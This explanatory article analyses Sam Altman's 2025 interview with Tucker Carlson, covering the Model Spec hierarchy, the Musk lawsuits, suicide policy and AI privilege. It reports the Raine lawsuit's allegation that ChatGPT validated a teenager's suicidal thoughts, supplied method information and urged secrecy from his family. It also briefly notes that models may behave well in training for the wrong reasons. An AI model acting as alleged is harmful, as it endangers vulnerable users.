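# Sam Altman's interview with Tucker Carlson, September 2025

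## What was the interview, and what lay behind it?

On Wednesday 10 September 2025 Tucker Carlson published an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Carlson is a former Fox News host who now runs his own programme, *The Tucker Carlson Show*. The episode, titled "Sam Altman on God, Elon Musk and the Mysterious Death of His Former Employee", lasts 56 minutes according to Pirate Wires (2025), a technology publication. They discussed the death for about five minutes. They spent much more time on what morals a machine has when hundreds of millions of people ask it for advice, and who chose those morals.

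There seems to be no official transcript, but Scraps from the Loft (*The Altman-Carlson Interview*), The Singju Post and Cockatoo (*Sam Altman on God, Elon Musk and the Mysterious Death*, which is timestamped) have published unofficial ones. The first two agree on most of the wording but look like they were produced by speech-recognition software (one has "Open Eye" for OpenAI), and both sometimes attribute one man's words to the other. For example, The Singju Post attributes "That's not crazy", a comment about a chatbot telling a suicidal person how to kill themselves, to Altman. Scraps from the Loft attributes it to Carlson, who was suggesting a position to Altman. That must be right, because in both versions Altman then denies that he meant this.

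Nobody gives a recording date, but two references in the conversation narrow it down. Altman refers to "the GPT-5 era", and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Carlson mentions a lawsuit over a suicide that ChatGPT appeared to assist, almost certainly *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents filed that suit on 26 August, so the two men almost certainly recorded the interview between then and 10 September.

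### ChatGPT and how OpenAI trains it

Altman, Musk and nine others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time of the interview, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Pirate Wires. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total weekly users at 1.2 billion.

The chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which OpenAI sets in two broad stages. In the first, software has the model predict each next fragment in an enormous body of writing, and adjusts the weights slightly after every guess so that the correct fragment would have scored higher. The result is called a base model. It can continue almost any text in almost any voice, so it makes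 a poor assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

In the second stage, the company trains the base model on examples of the answers it wants and on ratings of the model's own answers, which makes the wanted kind of answer more likely. This training shapes ChatGPT's manner, its refusals and its default behaviour, meaning what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. Altman told Carlson that the base model learns from all of humanity, good and bad, and that OpenAI then has to "align it to behave one way or another". OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document, describes how the company intends its models to behave. Carlson's moral questions were mostly about this second stage because people at the company make the choices there, although people also choose the text for the first.

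### Three events behind the questions

Carlson had publicly taken a side on the death of Suchir Balaji eight months before he asked Altman about it. Balaji, a researcher at OpenAI who had accused the company of breaking copyright law, died in November 2024, and the San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. In January 2025 Carlson devoted a 63-minute episode to Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, under the title *Mother of Likely Murdered OpenAI Whistleblower Reveals All*, followed by a call to investigate Altman. According to the blurb on Carlson's site, photographs of the scene "clearly show a murder".

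The second event came on 26 August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Carlson raised the case about a third of the way through the interview, and it led to the longest run of questions on any single decision OpenAI has to make.

The third was Altman's quarrel with Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. When Carlson asked for his version of it, Altman pointed out that Musk was Carlson's friend, and Carlson replied that he didn't understand the dispute well enough to have a position. Altman said he was grateful to Musk for helping to start OpenAI and had long looked up to him as a "jewel of humanity", but had "different feelings now". According to Altman, Musk told the others at OpenAI that they had no chance of success, then left to compete. He said Musk was understandably upset when OpenAI did well, and had since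 built a rival and tried to slow OpenAI down, partly by suing it.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, he says because it was a nonprofit. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), his complaint was that OpenAI blindsided him by creating a for-profit arm that drained the charity and enriched Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk told the jury, "It's not OK to steal a charity" (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

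Altman mentioned neither that allegation nor the dispute over control in his account to Carlson. In early 2018 Musk had proposed to take charge of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by folding it into Tesla, and the other founders refused. He left the board that February, citing a conflict with Tesla's AI work, and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Control was central to OpenAI's defence in court. Its lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit permanently, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not run the company alone. In testimony reported by AP, Altman repeated what he had told Carlson, that he had once admired Musk and felt Musk had abandoned OpenAI, and added that he had worried about Musk's attempts to gain more power over the company.

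Musk first sued in early 2024, dropped the case that June and filed again in August, as Gizmodo's *Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman Get Dark* recounts. The second suit was pending when Carlson asked his question. It went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, where Musk sought up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and they believed he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims the same day.

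That ruling does not settle which of the two stories is right. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing and did not decide the allegation about the charity. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

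Altman's remark about being sued covered more than this one case. In August 2025 Musk's companies X and xAI had sued OpenAI and Apple, alleging that the two defendants were working to shut out X and xAI's AI products. Musk's side later settled with Apple, and in September 2026 the judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed another xAI suit, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

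### The hour in order

Carlson opened by asking whether ChatGPT is alive. Altman said it wasn't and didn't seem alive to him either, since such systems do nothing until somebody asks them for something. He thought the illusion of life fades the more one uses them. His account fairly describes a chatbot but is less accurate for agents, which OpenAI also sells and which work through long tasks without a new prompt for each step.

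Carlson then said that a developer of the technology had told him the models lie. Altman replied that they hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods as fact, and that they used to do it all the time but now do it a little. To explain how this differs from lying, he imagined asking an early ChatGPT what year President Tucker Carlson was born. The correct answer is that there has never been such a president, but in the model's training text, a year usually followed questions like that, so the model gave a year as the most likely continuation. He said, without giving figures, that OpenAI had mostly trained this out and that he expected a complete solution.

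In the example, the model says something false without intending to deceive, so it isn't lying, though Altman never quite put it that way. He also muddied the point by saying the model assumes that the user must know best. Carlson said this sounded like an act of will, with a "spark of life" in it. Altman answered that he had to keep two ideas in mind at once: a big computer is multiplying very large grids of numbers, and yet using it feels like more than using a fancy calculator.

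Carlson then turned to religion. Altman said he saw nothing divine in the technology, and that he was Jewish and believed in something beyond what physics can explain. Carlson asked whether AI would give Altman more power than any living person. Altman replied that he used to worry about the concentration of power but now expected everyone who uses AI to become more capable. They then talked at length about ChatGPT's moral framework, and Altman pointed to the Model Spec and named himself as the person to hold accountable. Carlson asked where Altman's own morals came from, and whether he would accept a chatbot that opposed gay marriage, as Carlson said most Africans do.

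The Raine case brought up suicide, and Carlson widened the subject to assisted dying in countries where it is legal. He then asked whether Altman would let governments use the technology to kill people. Altman said OpenAI would not build attack drones, but he suspected that plenty of soldiers already ask ChatGPT for advice, and he didn't know exactly how to feel about that. When Carlson complained that he seemed untroubled, Altman said he had not had a good night's sleep since ChatGPT launched. *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* (Roytburg, 2025) places the admission about half an hour into the interview. Altman explained it by returning to suicide and the users whom ChatGPT had probably failed to save.

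When Carlson asked about totalitarian control, Altman said the policy he most wanted was AI privilege, which would give conversations with an AI legal protection like that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Carlson pressed him on whether OpenAI could sell what users type, and Altman said it could not. Carlson also pressed him on whether the company had taken copyrighted work without paying. Altman replied that OpenAI trains on publicly available information, and that fair use, the American rule permitting some unlicensed copying, is a good law for the purpose. The subject of copyright led Carlson to Balaji, and the two men then discussed Musk. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk declared on X, the day after the interview was published, that Balaji "was murdered".

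The last part of the hour was calmer. Carlson suggested that a machine wiser than people would push them from the centre of the world. Altman expected it to feel like having a very smart computer whose advice people would sometimes take and sometimes ignore.

Altman was sure that many people who do customer support by phone or computer would lose their work to AI, and that nurses would be largely unaffected because patients want a human being with them. AI tools had made programmers far more productive, and the world turned out to want much more software than it had been getting, but he could not tell whether there would be more or fewer programming jobs in five or ten years. He cited a figure he had recently heard, that about half of all jobs change significantly every 75 years (a little under 1 percent a year, at a steady rate). He thought AI would compress much of this change into a short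 period, after which the long-run total would look ordinary.

That is a thin basis for a forecast, and Altman admitted he did not know whether the figure was true. The reassuring part of his prediction is that AI will not push total turnover far above the historical rate, and he gave no argument for this beyond the rate itself. His customer-support prediction is firmer, though he gave no date for it. When Carlson pointed out that the last industrial revolution had brought revolutions and world wars, Altman said the world is now rich enough to absorb faster change, and cited how quickly people adapted to COVID.

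When Carlson asked about the downsides, Altman named engineered pandemics, then said he worries most about what nobody has thought of. As a small example, he said people had begun to pick up the rhythm of chatbot prose, including its dashes. Carlson took this as a reason for openness. He argued that a technology that shapes behaviour in ways nobody can predict is in effect a religion and ought to publish a catechism. Altman again pointed to the Model Spec.

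The final subject was faked voices and images. Carlson argued that once AI can imitate anyone, people will have to prove who they are, and that only biometrics such as fingerprints or face scans can do this, which will end privacy. Altman agreed that people will need to prove their identity but not that this requires biometrics. He said families can agree on a code word, and a president can sign an urgent message with a secret cryptographic key so that anyone can verify who sent it. Mostly he expected people to stop trusting convincing footage by default.

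Carlson objected that ordinary people are trying to shop online, not waiting for a president to announce a war. Altman returned to the family code word, which would not help a shop dealing with a stranger. He said more clearly that neither airlines nor banks should require biometrics, though he might prefer a fingerprint scan on his Bitcoin wallet to giving a bank all his details. Neither man mentioned Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded, whose device scans people's irises so they can prove online that they are human.

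## Who decides what ChatGPT treats as right and wrong, and how much power is that?

Carlson reasoned that if ChatGPT is only a machine, its morals must have come from whatever went into it. Altman first answered that the base model is trained on everything, including all of humanity's perspectives. Carlson objected that world literature is "at war with itself". He said the Marquis de Sade, an eighteenth-century French novelist who wrote about sexual cruelty, has nothing in common with the Gospel of John, and asked how OpenAI decided which was better.

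Altman pointed to the Model Spec. When Carlson asked what criteria it was based on and whom OpenAI had consulted, Altman mentioned "hundreds of moral philosophers" and people who had thought about the ethics of technology, and said the company ultimately had to make some decisions. He gave no criterion for choosing between moral systems at this point, though he later suggested a weighted average of humanity's views. The closest he came, according to The Singju Post's transcript, was to say that he likes the principle of treating adult users like adults, but that it has limits. He said ChatGPT should not help even a well-meaning biologist make new viruses, because society has an interest in nobody getting that help.

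Carlson then asked who specifically had made these decisions. Altman declined to name the members of OpenAI's model behaviour team. He said he was the person to hold accountable, since he or the board could overrule the team's decisions.

### Whom OpenAI consulted

OpenAI has documented a public consultation, though not the one Altman described. Two weeks before the interview came out, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different replies, ranked four candidate replies to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of replies, random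 rankings would agree 50 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This is weaker than public approval of the Spec. OpenAI showed participants replies, not the document itself. They all had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested, deferred or rejected others, and did not consult them on the final proposals. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot change.

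The post also mentions "expert input" but doesn't say whose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a mostly internal process in which any employee can propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves each update. Neither account mentions hundreds of moral philosophers. Altman may have been counting everyone who works on the ethics of technology, which his wording allows, but his claim remains unconfirmed.

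Altman was also more guarded about names than OpenAI had been. The survey post credits four core contributors and thanks 29 other people, including Altman, though those named may not be the people who settled the Spec's hardest questions.

In his answer on accountability, Altman made clear that he can overrule the people writing the rules, but not what would happen to him if he got something badly wrong. Users cannot vote him out, though they can switch to a rival, sue, or lobby for a law. The board can dismiss him, and did in November 2023, but within five days he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The survey post opens by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's power to overrule.

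### How the Model Spec ranks instructions

Much of the Spec concerns whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the highest level of authority had been called Platform and was equal to the System level. On 12 September 2025, two days after the interview came out, OpenAI renamed it Root and placed it above System. The table shows the resulting order, with details from the text OpenAI (2025) published that October.

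| Level | Who gives the instruction | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec | Nobody, in any conversation | No help with biological weapons |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | OpenAI | Different rules for younger users |
| Developer | A business building on the model | OpenAI | A shop's chatbot discusses only its products |
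| User | The person typing, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI and the developer; the user can also change a default by saying so | Stay truthful and objective |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | Users and developers, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

If two root rules conflict, the model should by default do nothing. In other conflicts, it should follow the higher-level instruction. Most of the Spec is at the lower levels, where users and developers can change it.

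Nothing in this ranks the Gospel of John above the Marquis de Sade, and a user can ask for an essay defending either. The firm limits are on what ChatGPT may help people do. It may not help someone torture another person, whatever the user's philosophy.

That is still a moral position, and a fairly liberal one, since it gives people wide freedom to think and ask what they like unless there is a risk of serious harm. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan and must not demand an ethical justification first. OpenAI defends this approach in its 2026 account by arguing that if a model obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. But helping the tobacco entrepreneur without comment is also a moral judgment, and an anti-smoking campaigner would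 make a different one.

The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI therefore reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy fundamentally the same. Under the new text, the model should warn people who seem to be making a mistake but leave the decision to them. The rule on controlling the side effects of the model's actions moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it.

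OpenAI has to train its models to follow the Spec, and it admits that they do not fully do so. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training can lag behind the text. Training can also instil something the Spec forbids, and it cannot cover every situation people will bring. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when circumstances change. Altman told Carlson that a written rule lets people see whether a behaviour they dislike is a bug or intended. He was right, but people also need to know how often the bug occurs, and OpenAI released a set of tests in March 2026 to measure this.

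### The weighted average

Altman denied that he was imposing his own views. He said that ChatGPT allows many things he disagrees with, and that it should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, meaning its users' view for now and eventually everyone's.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 600 think eating meat is fine and 400 think it is wrong. If "fine" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0, the average is 0.6, so a chatbot that averaged their opinions would call eating meat somewhat acceptable, which none of them believes. Under majority rule, it would say that eating meat is fine and contradict 400 people. If it adapted to each user, it would tell everyone what they already thought. Users would then have no reason to complain or reconsider, and the chatbot would have no answer for a new user whose opinion it did not know.

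If OpenAI tried to pick the answer closest to everyone's view, the result would depend on how it measured closeness. If it added up the distances, the majority's answer would be closest, with a total of 400 compared with 480 for the average (600 × 0.4 + 400 × 0.6). If it squared the distances first, so that large disagreements counted for more, the average would be closest, with a total of 240 compared with 400 for the majority's answer.

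Somebody must also decide whose opinions to count and how much weight to give them. If 400 of 1,000 users think eating meat is wrong, and each of them sends three times as many messages as each of the other 600, weighting opinions by messages turns the 400 into a majority with two thirds of the total weight. Counting all of humanity instead of only users can also reverse the result. If 1,500 out of 2,000 people who never use the chatbot think eating meat is wrong, including them makes that the view of 1,900 people out of 3,000. Better surveys would not remove these choices, because a survey of moral opinions does not include a rule for combining them.

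Carlson asked whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage, as most Africans do. Altman, who is married to a man, said there was a version of that he could accept. He said users should be free to have a problem with gay people, and the AI should not call those users wrong, immoral or dumb, though it might suggest another way of thinking about it. He added that the average African would probably object to some of his own views, and that he should be able to keep them too.

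Altman's answer was tolerant, but it didn't address Carlson's question about what position the AI should take. It described only what views users may hold. If OpenAI averaged the world's opinions, the result might well be against gay marriage, and Altman gave no sign of wanting that as ChatGPT's default.

The Spec does not work by averaging either. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI promises that adapting ChatGPT to different places will not override anything above guideline level, except to comply with the law. Objectivity is above that level, so a user in Lagos should get the same even-handed treatment of gay marriage as one in San Francisco, and either can ask for the case for one side. The legal exception could matter a good deal, though, in countries where the criminal code enforces the majority's morals. Altman was also willing to let local law change ChatGPT's answer on assisted dying,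 which Carlson raised next.

### Religion and the catechism

Behind these questions was Carlson's argument that until about 1945 every moral code appealed to a higher power. He gave Hammurabi, the Babylonian king and lawgiver, as an example. Altman had already said that he was not a biblical literalist, that he was somewhat confused about God, as he supposed most people were, and that he had never really felt any communication from a higher force. When Carlson asked where his moral framework came from, Altman said it probably came from his family, community, school and religion, as everyone's does. Carlson called this a very American answer and said the assumptions of Altman's upbringing would now spread to billions of people.

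Carlson's history is wrong, because Epicurus and Jeremy Bentham both built ethical systems without a divine lawgiver long before 1945. His underlying point is better. Altman's upbringing explains why he holds his values but gives nobody else a reason to share them, whereas a believer who cites God's command at least offers a reason. But if OpenAI appealed to God, it would still have to choose which scripture to apply to ChatGPT, because its users follow many religions or none.

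Carlson called AI a religion because people assume it is more powerful than they are and look to it for guidance. That definition is broad enough to include a supreme court, but his complaint does not depend on it. He objected that religions publish a catechism, a summary of what they teach, while ChatGPT has values that are not openly stated and so may guide people to conclusions without their noticing. In this exchange he asked only for openness about those values, though Pirate Wires took him to want the Bible as ChatGPT's catechism.

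Altman replied that the Model Spec is that document. It mostly meets the demand for openness, since anyone can read it, and OpenAI has given up its copyright so that anyone can reuse it. But it is still a poor way to inform users. Altman expects it to become "very long and very complicated", so few users are likely to know what is in it. OpenAI also says that the public version may omit details, and that users may not know about the system messages it uses to give a model further instructions.

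The larger gap is in how OpenAI justifies its moral choices. It explains many of its rules, but it also concedes in its 2026 account that intelligence alone cannot settle ethical trade-offs and that people still have to make value judgments. With his question about John and Sade, Carlson was asking how OpenAI makes those judgments. Altman first answered, in effect, that OpenAI consulted people and then decided. He later suggested a weighted average, but the Spec does not work that way.

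A Pirate Wires writer was torn between Altman and Carlson. The writer liked Altman's tolerance of different worldviews, but admitted that San Francisco would feel less creepy if the people in charge shared a moral vision.

### Using AI and controlling it

Altman worried less than he once did about the concentration of power, because people were already using chatbots to start businesses and produce new knowledge, and because he could accept a large gain in ability if billions of people shared it. He feared a small number of people gaining far more than the rest. He added that the trajectory could shift again.

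Altman's evidence is about the power people gain by using AI, but wide use does not spread the power to control it. A user can start a company with ChatGPT's help but cannot change a root rule or keep a model that OpenAI decides to retire, as it did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT in February 2026. Mowshowitz observed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses the February 2025 Spec, that whoever occupies the top level can change all the other rules. Competition limits this power because an unhappy customer can switch to another chatbot, but the rival company will also control the top level of its own rules.

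Even the power that comes from using AI is less evenly spread than Altman suggested. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, have models far more powerful than the ones they have released. A company can have good safety reasons for holding a model back, but until the model is released, the company's staff can use abilities that nobody else has. The gap between them and the public may grow even as everyone becomes more capable.

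Altman said he loses the most sleep over very small decisions about how the model behaves, because it talks to hundreds of millions of people. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, so a change that affected one in a thousand would reach 700,000 people. Roytburg's report in Fortune focused on this worry and described Altman as a Frankenstein-like figure haunted by the scale of his creation.

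OpenAI makes such decisions routinely. In March 2026 it trained one model to use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", according to its release notes. In October it made the model on its Free and Go plans less flattering but left the main model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints the company's notices. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of the Spec's detailed style guidance that same day. The public document therefore now gives less guidance on some of the small choices that Altman worries about most. Mowshowitz also objected to what the company counted as style, since the cuts extended to sections on loving humanity and being curious.

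Altman explained his own power least fully when he discussed military use. He ruled out attack drones and guessed that soldiers ask ChatGPT for advice. He also compared ChatGPT to kitchen knives, which their makers know will kill some people each year, rather than to rifles, which are made for killing.

Altman did not mention that in June 2025 the Pentagon had awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes, including some for warfighting. The contract gave OpenAI a better idea of how its technology would be used than an ordinary knife-maker has of its knives. In February 2026 OpenAI also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Altman said the terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Those terms still allow the technology to be part of a decision to kill, which Carlson had asked about.

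## What should ChatGPT do when a user talks about suicide, and who may read the conversation?

About two weeks before the interview, Matthew and Maria Raine had sued OpenAI and Altman personally over the death of their son Adam. When Carlson asked how ChatGPT had come to play a part in a suicide, Altman called the case a huge tragedy and moved on to OpenAI's general policy, so the interview contains almost nothing about Adam himself.

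### Raine v. OpenAI

In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC in October 2025, Adam's parents say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. They allege that it validated those thoughts, gave him information about methods and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. They say his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April, the month he died. They also say OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it.

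The Raines blame OpenAI's choices as well as the chatbot's replies. Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that their lawyers said they would prove OpenAI rushed its product to market for money. They also say OpenAI loosened its rules twice, first in May 2024, when it replaced a flat refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation, and again in February 2025, when it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content.

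Both dates match releases of the Model Spec, but the complaint's opening summary is selective. In the same passage of the May 2024 version, OpenAI also asked the model to encourage users to seek support, give them crisis resources and not suggest any method. If ChatGPT behaved as the parents describe, it broke OpenAI's written rule. The parents would still have to show that the company's design made that behavior likely.

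According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025 that Adam's full chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal and reported in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

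The 100 referrals do not rebut the central allegation, because a chatbot could recommend help 100 times over thousands of chats and still give dangerous answers in others. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts is more relevant to causation, though it could also support the parents' argument that vulnerable users needed better protection.

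No court has decided who is right. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge joined *Raine* with 11 other cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the group, which had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

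### The policy Altman described, and what OpenAI changed

Altman told Carlson that when users talk about suicide, ChatGPT repeatedly tells them to call a crisis line (988 in the United States), but OpenAI does not call the authorities. He said OpenAI might start alerting the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and it cannot reach the parents. It might also refuse to give minors, and perhaps adults in a fragile state, certain information, whatever reason they gave for wanting it. He admitted that they might find the information elsewhere, but didn't think this meant ChatGPT had to provide it.

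Altman's description of the policy was accurate but incomplete. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in a post that its staff review conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt someone else, and that staff may tell the police if the threat is imminent. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

On 16 September, six days after the interview, Altman published *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He now committed OpenAI to trying to contact the parents of an under-18 user with suicidal thoughts, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. For teenagers, he put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. He made no similar commitment about fragile adults. In October he announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions, saying it had new tools and could do so safely in most cases.

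On 29 September, OpenAI introduced the parental controls it had promised before the interview. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set quiet hours and switch off some features. If software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI notifies the parent, normally without sharing the conversation. The controls protect only families who have linked their accounts, and a teenager who wants to keep something secret has a reason not to link theirs.

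On 27 October OpenAI reported that it had retrained its main model with help from more than 170 clinicians. In OpenAI's automated tests, which used conversations about self-harm and suicide chosen for being difficult, the share of replies that met the company's own standard improved from 77 to 91 percent, leaving about one in eleven that still fell short.

To apply its rules for minors, OpenAI also has to know which users are minors. In January 2026 it began rolling out age prediction, which uses signals such as the hours when an account is active to estimate whether the user is under 18. This means OpenAI analyses adults' behaviour too. If the system is unsure, it applies the teenage rules, which adults can have removed by proving their age with a selfie or identity document.

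In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify when they might need support. This is easier to reconcile with adult freedom than a call to the police, because the user chooses it in advance. OpenAI also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, in which it had admitted its safeguards could weaken.

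### 1,500 people a week

Explaining why he slept badly, Altman said that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and about 10 percent of the world talks to ChatGPT. He concluded that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still kill themselves, and said they had probably talked to it about suicide.

Altman's figures are close but slightly high. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 14,000 a week. ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were about 8.5 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of about 1,200 deaths a week among users.

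The calculation assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, which may not be true. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, few small children use it, and people in distress may be more or less likely than others to turn to a chatbot. Altman's further claim, that most of these people probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT, does not follow from the calculation, because the 1,500 would include someone who used it that week only to fix a spreadsheet.

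The figure also doesn't measure how well ChatGPT responds. The same calculation would give about 2,000 deaths a week for the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026, even if ChatGPT had become much better at helping people. Altman also told Carlson that he constantly hears about lives ChatGPT has saved, but he didn't say how many.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated from conversations that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have chats with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week, 800 times Altman's figure of 1,500. The two numbers do not conflict, because his is a guess at deaths and OpenAI's is an estimate of people showing signs of risk, most of whom survive. The same person can also show those signs in many different weeks. Some people who die never mention suicide to a chatbot, so the 1,500 are not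 simply a subset of the 1.2 million.

OpenAI's estimate is more useful for deciding what ChatGPT should do, because it covers conversations in which a better reply might help. But the estimate depends on software recognising the signs, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

### The depressed teenager and the terminally ill adult

Carlson asked whether ChatGPT's official position was that suicide is bad. Altman said of course it was. Carlson pointed out that assisted suicide is legal in Canada and Switzerland, and asked whether Altman could imagine ChatGPT supporting it where the law allows it.

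Altman replied that OpenAI respects the laws of different societies. If a country's law allowed assisted dying for terminally ill people, he could imagine ChatGPT explaining the law, the reasons the person might not want to go ahead, and where to find help, but he said it should not advocate assisted dying. He also said, thinking aloud, that ChatGPT shouldn't be for or against things. That contradicts his first answer unless he meant it only for cases like this one.

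Carlson later told Altman that Altman had approved of steering terminally ill people towards suicide. Altman asked whether he saw no difference between a depressed teenager and a miserable 85-year-old with cancer. Carlson saw a "massive difference" but thought it irrelevant. He said countries that had legalised assisted dying were now killing people by the thousands for destitution, inadequate housing and depression. He thought any exception for the dying would be extended to others, so the safe rule was to oppose all killing. Altman called this "a coherent position" but did not say he agreed, and said he would like to think about it for longer than a few minutes in an interview.

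Carlson's argument has some support in Canada, where eligibility for assisted death widened within five years. The 2016 law required that a person's natural death be reasonably foreseeable, and Parliament removed that condition in 2021 after a Quebec court struck it down. But his description of who dies is wrong. Health Canada's report for 2023, the latest available when he spoke, counted 15,343 assisted deaths. Natural death was reasonably foreseeable in all but 622 of them, about 4 percent. Those 622 people also had to have a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability. Poverty and bad housing do not qualify anyone, and Parliament had postponed eligibility for mental illness alone until March 2027.

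The official categories may miss part of what worried Carlson, because they record a person's medical condition and not whether decent housing would have changed their mind. Almost half of those whose death was not foreseeable gave isolation or loneliness as one source of their suffering. In 2024 a committee advising Ontario's chief coroner described cases in which unmet social needs, including housing, played a part. As for depression, the Netherlands allows euthanasia for psychiatric suffering and recorded 219 such cases in 2024. This is evidence that the problem exists, but not that it causes thousands of deaths.

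Altman's principle of following local law creates a difficulty for ChatGPT. If a legislature extends assisted dying to people with depression, ChatGPT would have to present it as an option to the people Altman wanted to distinguish from the 85-year-old. OpenAI could avoid this by limiting such answers to cases of terminal illness in every country, but it would then be applying its own moral view instead of the country's. A chatbot also cannot confirm a diagnosis or be certain of a user's age, whereas in Canada two independent clinicians must assess each request. The most defensible approach may be for ChatGPT to state the law accurately, refer the person to a doctor, and respond to any distress they have expressed.

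### AI privilege, and who can read a chat

Altman argued for AI privilege, a legal protection for chats, on the grounds that the government cannot get what people tell a doctor or a lawyer. When Carlson asked whether the authorities could currently demand a user's chats, Altman said they could.

Altman overstated the legal protection for what patients tell their doctors. American federal courts recognise a privilege for conversations with lawyers and psychotherapists but no general one for physicians. He was right that conversations with chatbots have no such privilege. Under OpenAI's published policy, investigators can obtain basic account details with a subpoena but need a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats. Deleting a chat gave little protection at the time, because a court order in *The New York Times*' copyright suit had required OpenAI since May 2025 to keep most consumer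 conversations, even deleted ones. That requirement ended in late September.

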